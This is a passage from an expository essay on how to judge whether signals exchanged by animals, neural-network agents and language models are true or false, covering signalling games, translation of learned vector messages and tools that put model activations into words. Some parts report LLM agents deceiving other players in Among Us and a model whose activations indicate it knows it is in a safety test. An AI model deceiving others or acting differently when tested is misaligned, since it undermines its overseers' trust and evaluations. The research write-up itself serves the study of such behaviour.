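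A log of behaviour is poor evidence of listening, because a receiver's actions can match the signals even when it ignores them. If Revere could see the army from his own window, he would defend the road on one-lantern nights without looking at the tower. A receiver can also listen without the log showing it. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other picks its best reply from a payoff table that changes every round. The second agent relies on the announcement, but over many rounds it takes each action equally often after each announcement, so the log shows no connection between them.

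An experimenter can avoid both problems by intervening: hold everything else that the receiver observes fixed, change the message, and record how the receiver's action changes. Lowe and colleagues turn this into a measure called the causal influence of communication (CIC). For each of T test games, the program looks up the probability σᵢ(m) that the sender would send each message m, given what it observes in game i. It then feeds every possible message to the receiver and looks up the probability ρᵢ(a | m) of each action. The measure is

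CIC = (1/T) Σ σᵢ(m) · ρᵢ(a | m) · log [ρᵢ(a | m) / pᵢ(a)],

summed over all games i, messages m and actions a, where pᵢ(a) = Σ σᵢ(m) · ρᵢ(a | m) is the overall probability of action a in game i. If the receiver would do the same thing whatever the message, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the CIC.

Because the formula weights messages by σᵢ(m), it misses influence when the sender is certain to send one message. When the sexton sees the army on the road, he always hangs one lantern, so pᵢ(a) equals ρᵢ(a | one lantern) and the formula gives 0, even though Revere's action depends entirely on the signal. An experimenter can correct this by tossing a coin to choose between one and two lanterns, whatever the sexton sees. Each action then has an overall probability of 1/2, and the influence is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. The flaw probably mattered little in Lowe and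 colleagues' experiments, where the senders' choices stayed fairly random.

Removing the message is riskier than replacing it. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so a receiver given a row of zeros may do badly even if the messages never gave it any information. Lowe and colleagues warn of this, though their formal definition of positive listening compares the receiver's behaviour on a message with its behaviour on a row of zeros. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel and comparing the results. Substituting a message that the receiver often saw in training also avoids much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

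### Messages that predicted actions but changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on a small game. Each of two agents has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of their actions, and both agents see both tables. One agent, chosen at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and sends a symbol back. Both then act at the same time. The agents had either 2 actions and 4 symbols, 4 actions and 6 symbols, or 8 actions and 10 symbols, and their interests partly conflicted.

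With the same payoffs in every round, the agents learned no code. In most games they settled on one action each, including mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs for every round, to make the other agent's action harder to predict, and signs of communication appeared. One agent seemed to announce what it was about to do. To measure this, they used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

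SC = Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))].

The mutual information between message and action is 0 if the two are independent, and at most 0.69 nats with two actions. In the smallest games, it was 0.19 for learned messages and 0.001 for random ones. Another measure, which increases when a sender keeps one symbol for one concept, was also higher for the learned messages.

Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but made communication impossible by replacing every symbol an agent sent with a random one.

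| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents' signals corresponded to their actions just as consistently when nobody could receive the signals. Their rewards also hardly changed, from 1.43 with normal delivery to 1.42 with random symbols in the smallest games.

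The last two rows of the table point to the cause. Each agent used one network for both jobs, with separate outputs for messages and actions. To choose actions well, the network learned to group its inputs by the best action for each. The message output used the same groupings, so even without training it tended to give different symbols for different actions. With separate networks, about a quarter of the effect remained in the games with four actions, so Lowe and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the effect disappears completely.

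The intervention confirmed that the receivers weren't responding to the signals. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, the CIC was within 2 per cent of its minimum. The published minimum is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, whereas the printed formula implies a minimum of 0, so the program seems to have added a constant. With that minimum subtracted, the average CIC was 0.02 in the smallest games and about zero in the largest.

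The receivers had little need for the messages because they could observe the sender's payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action, leaving out the agent's message did not significantly reduce the networks' accuracy.

An observer could still give these messages a codebook in which each symbol means the action that most often follows it. The messages would then be true more often than chance, even in the games where no agent received them. If further training weakened the link between symbols and actions, the truth rate would fall and the observer might report a rise in lying, although nobody had been misled. A truth rate for ignored signals describes a regularity in the sender, which may interest a third party who wants to predict its behaviour, but it does not measure honesty between the two agents. If meaning is read from how receivers respond,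 ignored signals have no meaning and therefore no truth rate.

### Agents that coordinate without sharing a code

A receiver can respond to a signal without interpreting it as the sender does. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, placed the sender and receiver of a Lewis game in separate environments, to imitate agents that perceive the world very differently. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. One action is right for each colour, and both agents get 1 if the receiver chooses it and −1 otherwise. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the light, and neither knows which action goes with which colour.

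Each agent both sends and receives signals. For each signal, it keeps one set of totals for the rewards it has earned by sending the signal in each state, and another for the rewards it has earned by taking each action after receiving it. It favours the signals and actions that have earned the most reward, and the learning rule does not connect the two sets of totals.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times with two agents. After 10,000 rounds, the agents earned the maximum reward. To see whether they shared an interpretation, Kondylidis and colleagues checked whether the sender would have taken the receiver's action if it had received its own signal. In about 40 per cent of runs it nearly always would have, and in another 40 per cent it almost never would have. The second pattern can look like this, if red calls for an open switch and green for a closed one:

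| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's action | Sender's own action on that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Red | A | Agent 2 opens | Close |
| Agent 1 | Green | B | Agent 2 closes | Open |
| Agent 2 | Red | B | Agent 1 opens | Close |
| Agent 2 | Green | A | Agent 1 closes | Open |

Every round succeeds. Kondylidis and colleagues call these rounds successful misunderstandings, which is right only if an agent's response to a signal fixes what the agent means by sending it. One can equally say that the pair has two codes, one for each direction, as in Graesser and colleagues' pairs, whose agents could not understand copies of themselves. If the observer interprets each signal by its receiver's response, A means "red" when agent 1 sends it and "green" when agent 2 does, and all four signals are true.

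The mismatch can still lead an agent to a false belief about the world. Agent 1 sends A for red and earns a reward. If it assumes its partner responds to A as it would itself, it wrongly concludes that closing the switch is right for red.

It also causes trouble when agents meet new partners. In a second phase of another 10,000 rounds, Kondylidis and colleagues either added an agent or let agents that had been kept apart play together.

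| Agents in the first phase | Reward | Rounds in which the sender would have acted like the receiver | Change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | That pair may also play | 0.71 |

Because each failure subtracts a point, a reward of 0.80 means success in 90 per cent of rounds. The two-agent average includes both pairs that shared an interpretation, which adapted to the newcomer, and pairs that did not, which were generally unable to recover. When four agents were split into two groups and played only with members of the other group, they did no better than the restricted trio, earning a reward of 0.68 after the restriction ended.

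Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that ensuring a shared interpretation requires at least three agents, each able to interact with every other. They infer this from simulations, including some with three states or uneven rewards, but do not prove it. These conditions are also sufficient when all agents use the same two signals and coordinate perfectly. In that case, agent 2 responds correctly to both agent 1 and agent 3, so those two must send the same signal for red. Agent 1 responds correctly to agent 3, so it would also respond correctly to its own signals. This argument doesn't work with two agents, or with two groups whose members play only with the other group, because it no longer links the signals an agent sends to how that agent responds to signals.

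The second condition is stronger than necessary, because the same argument works for five agents in a ring, each playing both roles with its two neighbours. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that a core of three agents is enough in a larger population, since any agent that coordinates with a core member can be assumed to share the core's interpretation. An observer who cannot arrange such a core should record who received each signal as well as who sent it.

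### Reports and commands

The vervets' leopard call, like the sexton's lantern, could be a command, which would make it neither true nor false. Lewis suggested in 1969 distinguishing reports from commands by asking who has to deliberate. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger 2007) builds this test into a signalling game. A signal is a report if the receiver must deliberate and the sender need not, and a command if the sender must deliberate and the receiver must not. Deliberation here can be any processing of information that leads to an output such as a decision, so the test doesn't require conscious thought.

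By this test, Huttegger suggests, the vervets' leopard call may be a command, because monkeys that hear it immediately run up a tree. The snake call may be a report, because monkeys that hear it stand on their hind legs, look around and then have to decide what to do. This distinction can greatly change a truth rate. California ground squirrels have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. These calls are false under a codebook that defines each call by type of predator, but the squirrels have made no mistake if the "air" call is a command to flee and the "ground" call is a report that something is approaching.

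In Huttegger's model, the agents earn a payoff only if the right action is taken and the right agent deliberates. In one state, the sender must deliberate and the receiver must act at once. In the other, the sender must pass on what it sees and let the receiver deliberate. The payoffs therefore determine in advance which state calls for a command. An observer of trained networks would have to infer this from how each agent processes the signal, but a network may do the same amount of computation on every input.

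*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen 2025) reports two objections to the deliberation test. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke 2012) argues that linguists do not identify commands by finding out who deliberated. The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that a report should identify the state but leave the action open, while a command should do the reverse. But once Huttegger's agents have learned to coordinate, every signal identifies both.

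Zollman's own test uses a game with one sender and two receivers that must take different actions. Suppose that Boston has two companies of militia. If the British come by land, the first must defend the road and the second the bridge. If they come by sea, the companies must swap places. The sexton can coordinate them in two ways:

- He shows both companies the same signal, A for land and B for sea. Each company knows its own job in each case. A identifies the state, but not what a company that sees it will do, so it is a report.
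- He sends A to whichever company should defend the road and B to the other. A identifies the action, but he sends it to somebody in both states, so it is a command.

The test is inconclusive for the original lantern code, where one lantern identifies both the approach by land and the defence of the road. The response reading has the opposite fault, because it assigns states even to the sexton's commands. A is the right signal for the first company only if the British come by land, and for the second only if they come by sea. An observer could therefore calculate a truth rate for these signals without recognising them as orders.

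Chen adds a game in which reports and commands can occur together. The sender's message has two parts, and the receiver also makes its own observation. In some codes the agents can learn, one part of the message indicates whether the receiver can act on the other part alone or must combine it with its own observation. Chen reads this part as marking the other as a command or a report, much as grammar does in many languages. But Chen concedes that one could also read it as another report, about whether the receiver's own observation matters.

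The ambiguity may be a real feature of simple signals. Franke describes the meanings that evolve in Lewis games as apparent hybrids of assertion and command, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that many animal signals are both. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list tells a shopper what to put in the bag, a mismatch means the contents of the bag are wrong, but if it is an inventory of the bag, a mismatch means the list is wrong. A hen's food call both directs and describes. It brings the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat", but it can feed them only if there is food, so it also means "here is food".

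In Millikan's account, the hen's call leads directly to the chicks' action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and drawing a conclusion. The call's descriptive side still has a truth condition, which is whatever must hold for the receiver's proper response to do its job. If the hen calls where there is no food, the call is false even though it is also a command. This gives the response reading a principled defence, because the observer can work out what the signal describes from what must hold for the response it directs to succeed.

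Whether an observer follows Huttegger or Millikan can change the truth rate considerably. Suppose a record contains 60 leopard calls, 24 given with a cat present, and 40 snake calls, 36 given with a snake present. If both calls have a descriptive side, 60 per cent of the 100 calls are true. If leopard calls are pure commands, only the snake calls count, and 90 per cent of those are true.

### How many messages make a claim

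The same question arises when agents speak English. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language-model agents, all running on Llama 3.2, play 1,100 games of Among Us. Most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a map, and a few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

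Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini model to sort 34,882 utterances by what each was used to do. Directives try to get others to act, as in "Let's all check Electrical next." Representatives commit the speaker to the truth of a claim, such as having seen another player near the body. The other categories are promises, expressions of feeling, and declarations such as a formal verdict.

Directives made up 98 per cent of the utterances. Representatives made up 1.7 per cent of what impostors said and 0.5 per cent of what crewmates said. If only representatives can be true or false, a truth rate for this dialogue would be based on about 170 to 600 utterances.

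The true share of claims is probably larger. When Milkowski and Weninger ran the classifier three times, only 40.9 per cent of the utterances got the same label every time. Each of the others must have received at least one label other than "directive", so such labels must have made up at least about 20 per cent of all labels across the three runs. The figure of 98 per cent therefore cannot hold for every run. Two human coders also disagreed on 28 per cent of a sample of 50 utterances. A single label can also hide a claim, because "Vote for Red, he was standing over the body" is both a directive and an accusation that may be false.

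A separate classification of deceptive utterances labelled 91 per cent as equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger define as vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, and only 2 per cent as outright falsification. This result fits awkwardly with the first classification, because a directive is not technically true either. But an impostor can mislead a crew by sending it to the wrong room. A codebook for claims has no entry for that suggestion, whereas an analyst using the response reading can check whether following it was the crew's best action. This check measures the quality of the advice, and reporting the result as a truth rate without saying so would be misleading.

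### Obedient and gullible receivers

Suppose Revere misremembers the code and goes to the shore whenever he sees one lantern, while the sexton still hangs one lantern for land. On the response reading, one lantern now means "sea" and the sexton's signals are false, although the mistake is Revere's. The main objection to taking meaning from response alone is that it lets the receiver determine what the sender has said.

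Responses are also a poor guide to a signal's meaning when receivers are gullible or obedient. In Ohsawa's one-bit game, the informed sender's bits would count as false while receivers trusted them and as true once receivers learned to reverse them. If a subordinate animal gives up its food whenever a dominant one makes a certain call, and giving up food is never the subordinate's best action, the call would count as false every time, even if it makes no claim. If the observer used the dominant animal's payoff instead, the call would count as true whenever that animal was hungry.

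The best reply draws on Millikan's condition that the response must be the receiver's *proper* one. In her theory, a signal's proper function is roughly the past effect that explains why senders and receivers keep using it. One lantern remained in use because it sent Revere to the road when the British came by land. If he goes to the shore one night, the lantern still means "land", and he has misunderstood a true signal. If the subordinate animal gives up its food because it would otherwise be attacked, giving it up is the best action after all, and the call works as a threat that can be empty or real.

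On this account, receivers can't stay gullible indefinitely, because they keep responding to a signal only if doing so benefits them often enough. The response need not help most of the time. Millikan's example is the blink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A monkey may likewise be right to run up a tree at every call even if most calls are false alarms, because ignoring a single real leopard is worse than making many unnecessary climbs.

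An observer of trained agents can apply this reply by taking the codebook from a period when interventions show that the receiver listened, and when it got more reward by listening than it would have by ignoring the signal. If the sender later departs from that codebook, its signals are false, and if the receiver does, it has misunderstood. But this method doesn't read meaning from the response alone, because listening increases reward only if the sender's signals have some reliable connection with the state. The method also requires such a period, and Ohsawa's one-bit game has no stable one.

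## Translating messages by matching the beliefs they produce

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) compares messages by what a listener could conclude from them about the sender's situation. On this view, a vector of numbers and an English phrase mean the same thing if they support the same belief. This allows translation between networks and people, even though nobody speaks both languages and no text exists in both. By contrast, a dictionary compiled from senders' logs pairs a message with the states in which senders use it, and the response reading pairs it with the receiver's action.

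"Translating Neuralese" uses the word "neuralese" for the vectors that networks learn to send each other. The translator needs records of networks playing a game and of people playing the same game in English. In one of the paper's games, two cars in thick fog must reach their goals without colliding, and the drivers can coordinate only by sending each other messages.

### The belief that a message supports

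Let s be the sender's state, c the listener's context (whatever the listener itself observes), and σ the sender's rule. The belief that message m supports is

β(s | m, c) = σ(m | s) · P(s, c) / Σ σ(m | s′) · P(s′, c),

where the sum runs over all states s′. This is Bayes' rule. The listener starts from how likely each state is given what it sees, multiplies by how often senders transmit m in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Godfrey-Smith's list of new probabilities is the same thing without the listener's context.

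To compare m with an English phrase w, the translator calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs,

D(m, w, c) = Σ β(s | m, c) · log [β(s | m, c) / β(s | w, c)],

and averages it over contexts. It translates m as the phrase with the smallest average. The averaging matters because two messages can agree in one context and differ in another. If the listener sees a large orange bird and a small grey one, "large" and "orange" pick out the same bird, but they come apart when both birds are orange.

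Suppose a car is equally likely to be in the intersection or clear of it. The network sends message m 90 per cent of the time when the car is in the intersection and 10 per cent of the time when it is clear, so the probability that the car is in the intersection, given m, is 0.9. Human drivers use three phrases, and the context gives no further information about where the car is.

| Phrase | Use when in the intersection | Use when clear | Probability of "in the intersection" given the phrase | Divergence from m | Use in the situations where the network sends m |
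|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossing" | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 37% |
| "Okay" | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.37 | 50% |
| "All clear" | 10% | 40% | 0.2 | 1.15 | 13% |

Belief matching translates m as "crossing". A conventional translation program would choose the phrase that people use most often in the same situations, "okay", from which the listener learns nothing. Andreas and colleagues give a starker example in their slides. Faced with a difficult formula, one speaker says "not sure" and another says "yes", so a program that pairs messages by shared situations can translate "not sure" as "yes".

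Once m is translated as "crossing", the ordinary meaning of the English word serves as the codebook, and 10 per cent of the network's messages are false. Messages can therefore be false under belief matching, but how often depends on the available phrases. If people also said "probably crossing" in situations that made the probability exactly 0.9, the translator would choose that phrase instead, and it would be hard to call any single use of it false.

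### Whether "hexagon" becomes "many" or "few"

Matching beliefs doesn't always lead to the right action. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language with a name for each of three shapes and another with only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. Suppose the shapes are a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally common. "Many" leaves the hexagon and the octagon equally likely, so the listener has no reason to prefer either lever. If it pulls the lever for small shapes, it will be wrong whenever the shape is the hexagon.

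| Translation of "hexagon" | Listener's belief | Divergence | Lever | True by speakers' use of the word | True on the response reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many" | Hexagon or octagon, 1/2 each | 0.69 | Small (wrong) | Yes | No |
| "Few" | Triangle, for certain | Infinite | Large (right) | No | Yes |

A translator that matches beliefs chooses "many", and one that matches behaviour chooses "few". Andreas and colleagues remark that the second translator might have to "lie" to get the right lever pulled. The sender named the shape correctly in either case, so whether the listener receives a true message depends only on the translator. Judged by how speakers use the two words, a log of this sender's messages would be 100 per cent true if translated by belief and 67 per cent true if translated by behaviour. Someone who read only the behaviour-based translation might accuse the sender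 of lying about hexagons.

The last column reverses the verdicts, because "few" prompts the listener to pull the lever for large shapes, which is the best action for a hexagon. An interpreter whose only job is to get the right lever pulled should therefore say "few". Each translator looks truthful by its own standard of meaning. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand what a network was communicating as well as to work with it. Matching beliefs is also better for measuring how often messages are true.

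### How much reward the translation can cost

Andreas and colleagues prove that belief matching limits how much reward the listener can lose. If the average divergence between each message and its translation is at most D, the listener's expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than it would be if the listener knew the sender's language.

The proof covers a game with one message and one action. Both agents receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on their observations and the action but not on the message. The listener is rational, meaning it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. To form that belief, it must know how speakers of its own language choose messages. The translator must know this for both languages to calculate D. The proof for a single context follows.

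1. By Pinsker's inequality, two beliefs with a divergence of D give any event probabilities that differ by at most √(D/2).
2. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any one action also differs by at most √(D/2) between the two beliefs.
3. The listener may overrate the action it takes by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. The total loss is at most 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

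For "crossing", D is 0.037 and the loss is at most 0.27. If D is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The divergence for "hexagon" and "many" is 0.69, which is above that threshold, and the listener in the table does lose the entire reward.

The published proof has a gap when there are several contexts. It averages the divergence over contexts in which both messages are likely, but it averages the reward over all contexts. A phrase that agrees with m where both are common, but misleads the listener elsewhere, could have a small D and still reduce the reward. Averaging the divergence over the contexts in which the sender transmits m fixes this.

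### When interests conflict

The proof uses only the listener's reward, so its guarantee covers the listener but not the sender. It holds even if the two want different things, as long as the sender's rule stays fixed. Suppose the listener earns 0.15 for waiting, 1 for driving on if the other car is clear, and 0 for driving on if it is not. Given the original message m, driving on is worth 0.1, so the listener waits. Given the translation "crossing", driving on appears to be worth 0.2, so the listener drives on and loses 0.05 on average, well within the bound. A sender that earns 1 if the listener waits and 0 otherwise gets 0 instead of 1.

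Conflict also makes the sender's rule unlikely to stay fixed. A sender that benefits from making others wait can start to send m when it is nowhere near the intersection. The translator would still translate m as "crossing", so the new messages would correctly count as false, but the value of D calculated from earlier games would no longer limit the listener's loss. If the researchers kept refitting the translator to the latest games, its translation of m would drift towards "okay", and the log would no longer show these messages as lies.

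A deeper difficulty is that β describes what a listener who knows the sender's rule *should* believe. Andreas and colleagues grant that people and networks don't generally calculate such probabilities explicitly, though earlier work found that both can behave roughly as if they did. A deceived listener, however, doesn't know the sender's rule. In Ohsawa's one-bit game, belief matching would translate the bit 1 as "the state is 0", which makes 75 per cent of the bits true when half the senders are informed. The translated log would not show the mistaken beliefs of receivers who took the bits at face value.

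### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the translator on three games. In two of them, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the sender must indicate one of the two. The third is the driving game. They recorded 382 rounds of it between paid volunteers, who could type messages of one to three words. The networks' messages were vectors of 64 numbers, with random noise added.

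The main test in *Translating Neuralese* measures belief. A listener gets a translated message and two possible states, and guesses which one the sender was in, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Andreas and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the human data and used it as the listener instead of real people. The model matched real people's judgements 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for both birds and driving.

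| Game and direction | Random phrase or vector | Conventional translation | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, network to human model | 50% | 72% | 86% |
| Colours, human to network | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Birds, network to human model | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| Birds, human to network | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Driving, network to human model | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Driving, human to network | 50% | 45% | 61% |

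Without translation, networks interpreted each other's messages correctly 100, 95 and 85 per cent of the time in the three games, and the human model interpreted people's messages correctly 83, 77 and 77 per cent of the time. For colours, the human model did slightly better with translated neuralese (86 per cent) than with people's own descriptions (83 per cent). Andreas and colleagues infer that the network described colours better than people did and that the translation preserved this advantage.

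How well these results carry over to real listeners depends on how often the model agrees with people. In a choice between two states, every disagreement between the model and a person turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the model agrees with people as often on translated messages as it did in the check, people would score at least 69 per cent on colours (86 minus 17) and 52 per cent on birds. In this worst case, the colour result is still well above chance, but the bird result is barely above it. The driving result, 57 per cent, is close to chance even before subtracting for disagreement.

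A second test of the driving game measured reward. The researchers replayed recorded human games, translated the person's messages for a network, and let the network drive the other car. The network earned 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with conventional translation and 1.35 with random messages, compared with 1.93 when two networks played together. Cars completed the task about 67 per cent of the time with either translation method. Since the replayed person could not react to the network, the test covers translation only from human to network.

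The translator can choose only among phrases that people used in the same game. Andreas and colleagues show that this is enough if some group of people plays as the network does. For example, some drivers might give absolute positions while others use a separate vocabulary to give relative ones. If the network's messages produce exactly the same beliefs as one vocabulary, the translator won't use the other, however common it is. But if no human strategy matches the network's, the translator still returns the nearest phrase, so the reader needs to see the divergence to know how close the match is.

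### Messages as logical formulas

A phrase can fit a vector well in one situation without sharing its truth conditions. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017) tests directly for shared truth conditions. A sender network sees up to 20 objects, some of which are targets, and sends a vector of 64 numbers. A receiver network sees the objects but not which are targets, and decides separately for each object whether it is a target. The networks never saw any language. For comparison, Andreas and Klein had 4,170 descriptions that people had written for the same kind of task, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle", each paired with a logical formula.

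They kept a message fixed and replaced the objects with those from other scenes. The receiver's decisions then show which objects the message picks out in each scene, and one can compare these with the objects that satisfy the human formula. If a person and a network both describe a set of green squares, a new scene with green circles will distinguish "green" from "square".

| Prediction of what the receiver will select | Objects correct | Whole scenes correct | All sampled scenes correct |
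|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only exact copies of the original targets | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Whatever satisfies the human formula | 92% | 63% | 35% |

About a third of the messages behaved exactly like the human formula in every scene tested. The task also avoids the conflict over "hexagon", because the receiver acts by saying which objects the message applies to, so its behaviour can hardly differ from its belief.

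Andreas and Klein then looked for logical operations among the vectors. They took pairs of messages that behaved like a formula and its negation, and calculated the single matrix that best turned the first vector of each pair into the second. When they applied this matrix to new messages, the receiver treated the resulting vectors as the negation for 97 per cent of objects, but only 45 per cent of messages were correct in all scenes. For "or" and "and", they used a matrix that combined two vectors. This got 92 and 90 per cent of objects right, but only 19 and 37 per cent of messages right in all scenes. The "and" result is less impressive than it looks, since predicting only exact copies of the original targets already gets 81 per cent of objects right. All three tests used only messages that already matched a known formula exactly, so they show that those messages have logical structure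 but not whether the rest of the code does.

A follow-up shows that a weak translator could easily make an accurate sender look unreliable. UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a project on a site about representations in neural networks, used scenes of five objects, 72 rules such as "red and circle", and messages made of 12 numbers. The receiver reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but a separate network trained to translate the messages into rules recovered the exact rule only 38 per cent of the time. Different rules can select the same objects, but counting those as correct raised the score only to 43 per cent. Much of the failure was bad grammar, since only 61 per cent of the translations were meaningful rules, and 71 per cent of those selected the right objects. An observer who trusted this translator would judge more than half the messages wrong, even though the receiver almost always understood them.

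### Putting the vectors of language models into words

Vector messages have returned with agents built on language models. These agents normally write text to each other, so the sender must turn its internal vectors into words and the receiver must turn them back. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this the language bottleneck and reviews methods that avoid it. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes Interlat, a system in which one agent passes its final layer's vectors directly to another, which processes them with a small trained adapter. Anyone who wants to know whether such messages are true must first put them into words.

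The closest available tools translate activations, the vectors that a language model computes internally as it processes text. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The final versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

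These two modules also play a Lewis game, with the activation as the state and the description as the signal. The reward depends on how well the vector is rebuilt, so the modules could succeed while giving English words private meanings. In some early runs, the text degenerated into nonsense while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both modules on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point. They then checked the descriptions in several ways.

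- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction fell only slightly, whereas a code that depended on particular words or their order should have failed. A private code could survive only if it shifted whole families of synonyms together.
- They edited a description and observed the effect on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, rebuilt both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though only about half the attempts succeeded.
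- They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare individual claims in the descriptions with the text that Opus had processed. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text.

The last check covers only claims about the input. Claims about what the model itself represents, such as that it is taking part in a safety test, can't be checked against a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the conditions and looked for the expected shift in the descriptions. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often, or no more often, after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This supports comparisons between conditions, but the researchers note that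 it doesn't establish how strongly the model "believes" anything.

Fluent descriptions can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the better method answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly from the activations. The same model also scored 64 per cent when given the original text instead of activations, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that a method reads anything beyond the input.

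Li and colleagues then trained the target model on invented facts about invented people. Neither method correctly extracted any of these facts from its activations. When they instead taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, the verbalizer answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question. A faithful translator should have scored zero, because the target had never learned the facts. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers. The experiments don't cover natural language autoencoders, but they show that a false statement in a translation may originate with the translator.

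Two more recent methods make it easier to find where an error arose. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate, unchanged model answer questions about that text. A reader can inspect the reconstructed text, but it mainly recovers the input. Li and colleagues distinguish the input from what the target model adds to it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for several models, with a small adapter for each. Removing components in turn showed that the adapter supplies the factual evidence from the activation, while tuning the decoder mainly improves how it performs the task.

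Li and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which finds inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers and checks whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. The same test would suit vectors that one agent sends to another, but it would not show which parts of a vector the receiver uses.

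## What allows a message to be false: ideal conditions and function

If every use of a signal helps to fix its meaning, no use can be false, as Birch proved for Skyrms's account. In accounts that allow falsehood, a signal's meaning depends on one set of conditions and its truth on another. People treat a fuel gauge this way. The needle's top position means "full" because a full tank would put the needle there if the wiring were sound. If the needle sticks at the top, the reading is false whenever the tank is not full, however long the fault lasts.

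The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a representation's content depends on what would cause it under ideal conditions, which he called "fidelity conditions". These conditions are hard to specify without presupposing the meaning. For example, it would be circular to say that a call means "leopard" because monkeys would give it only for leopards if they never misused it.

One explanation is that the call has the biological function of indicating leopards, so a false call is a malfunction. Birch doubts that this suits signals between animals, because a sender that profits from a false call may be working perfectly. He also doubts that selection would ever favour calls because they rule out every other state, since a call can be useful without ruling out any. He looks for the ideal conditions in game theory instead.

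### The nearest separating equilibrium

Birch proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's present behaviour. In his evolutionary models, a population is at an equilibrium when selection no longer changes its mix of strategies, and the equilibrium is separating when each state has its own signal. The observer works out which states the signal would exclude at the nearest separating equilibrium and takes the remaining states as its meaning.

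Senders can then use a signal falsely by sending it in a state in which they would never send it at that equilibrium. For the sloppy sexton, the nearest separating equilibrium is the original lantern code, so one lantern means "land" and the signals he sends by mistake are false.

Skyrms had come close to this idea. Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, quotes Skyrms calling the propositional notion of meaning "an abstraction from one kind of information in perfect equilibrium". Birch adds a way of choosing the equilibrium when the population is not at one.

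### Begging for water

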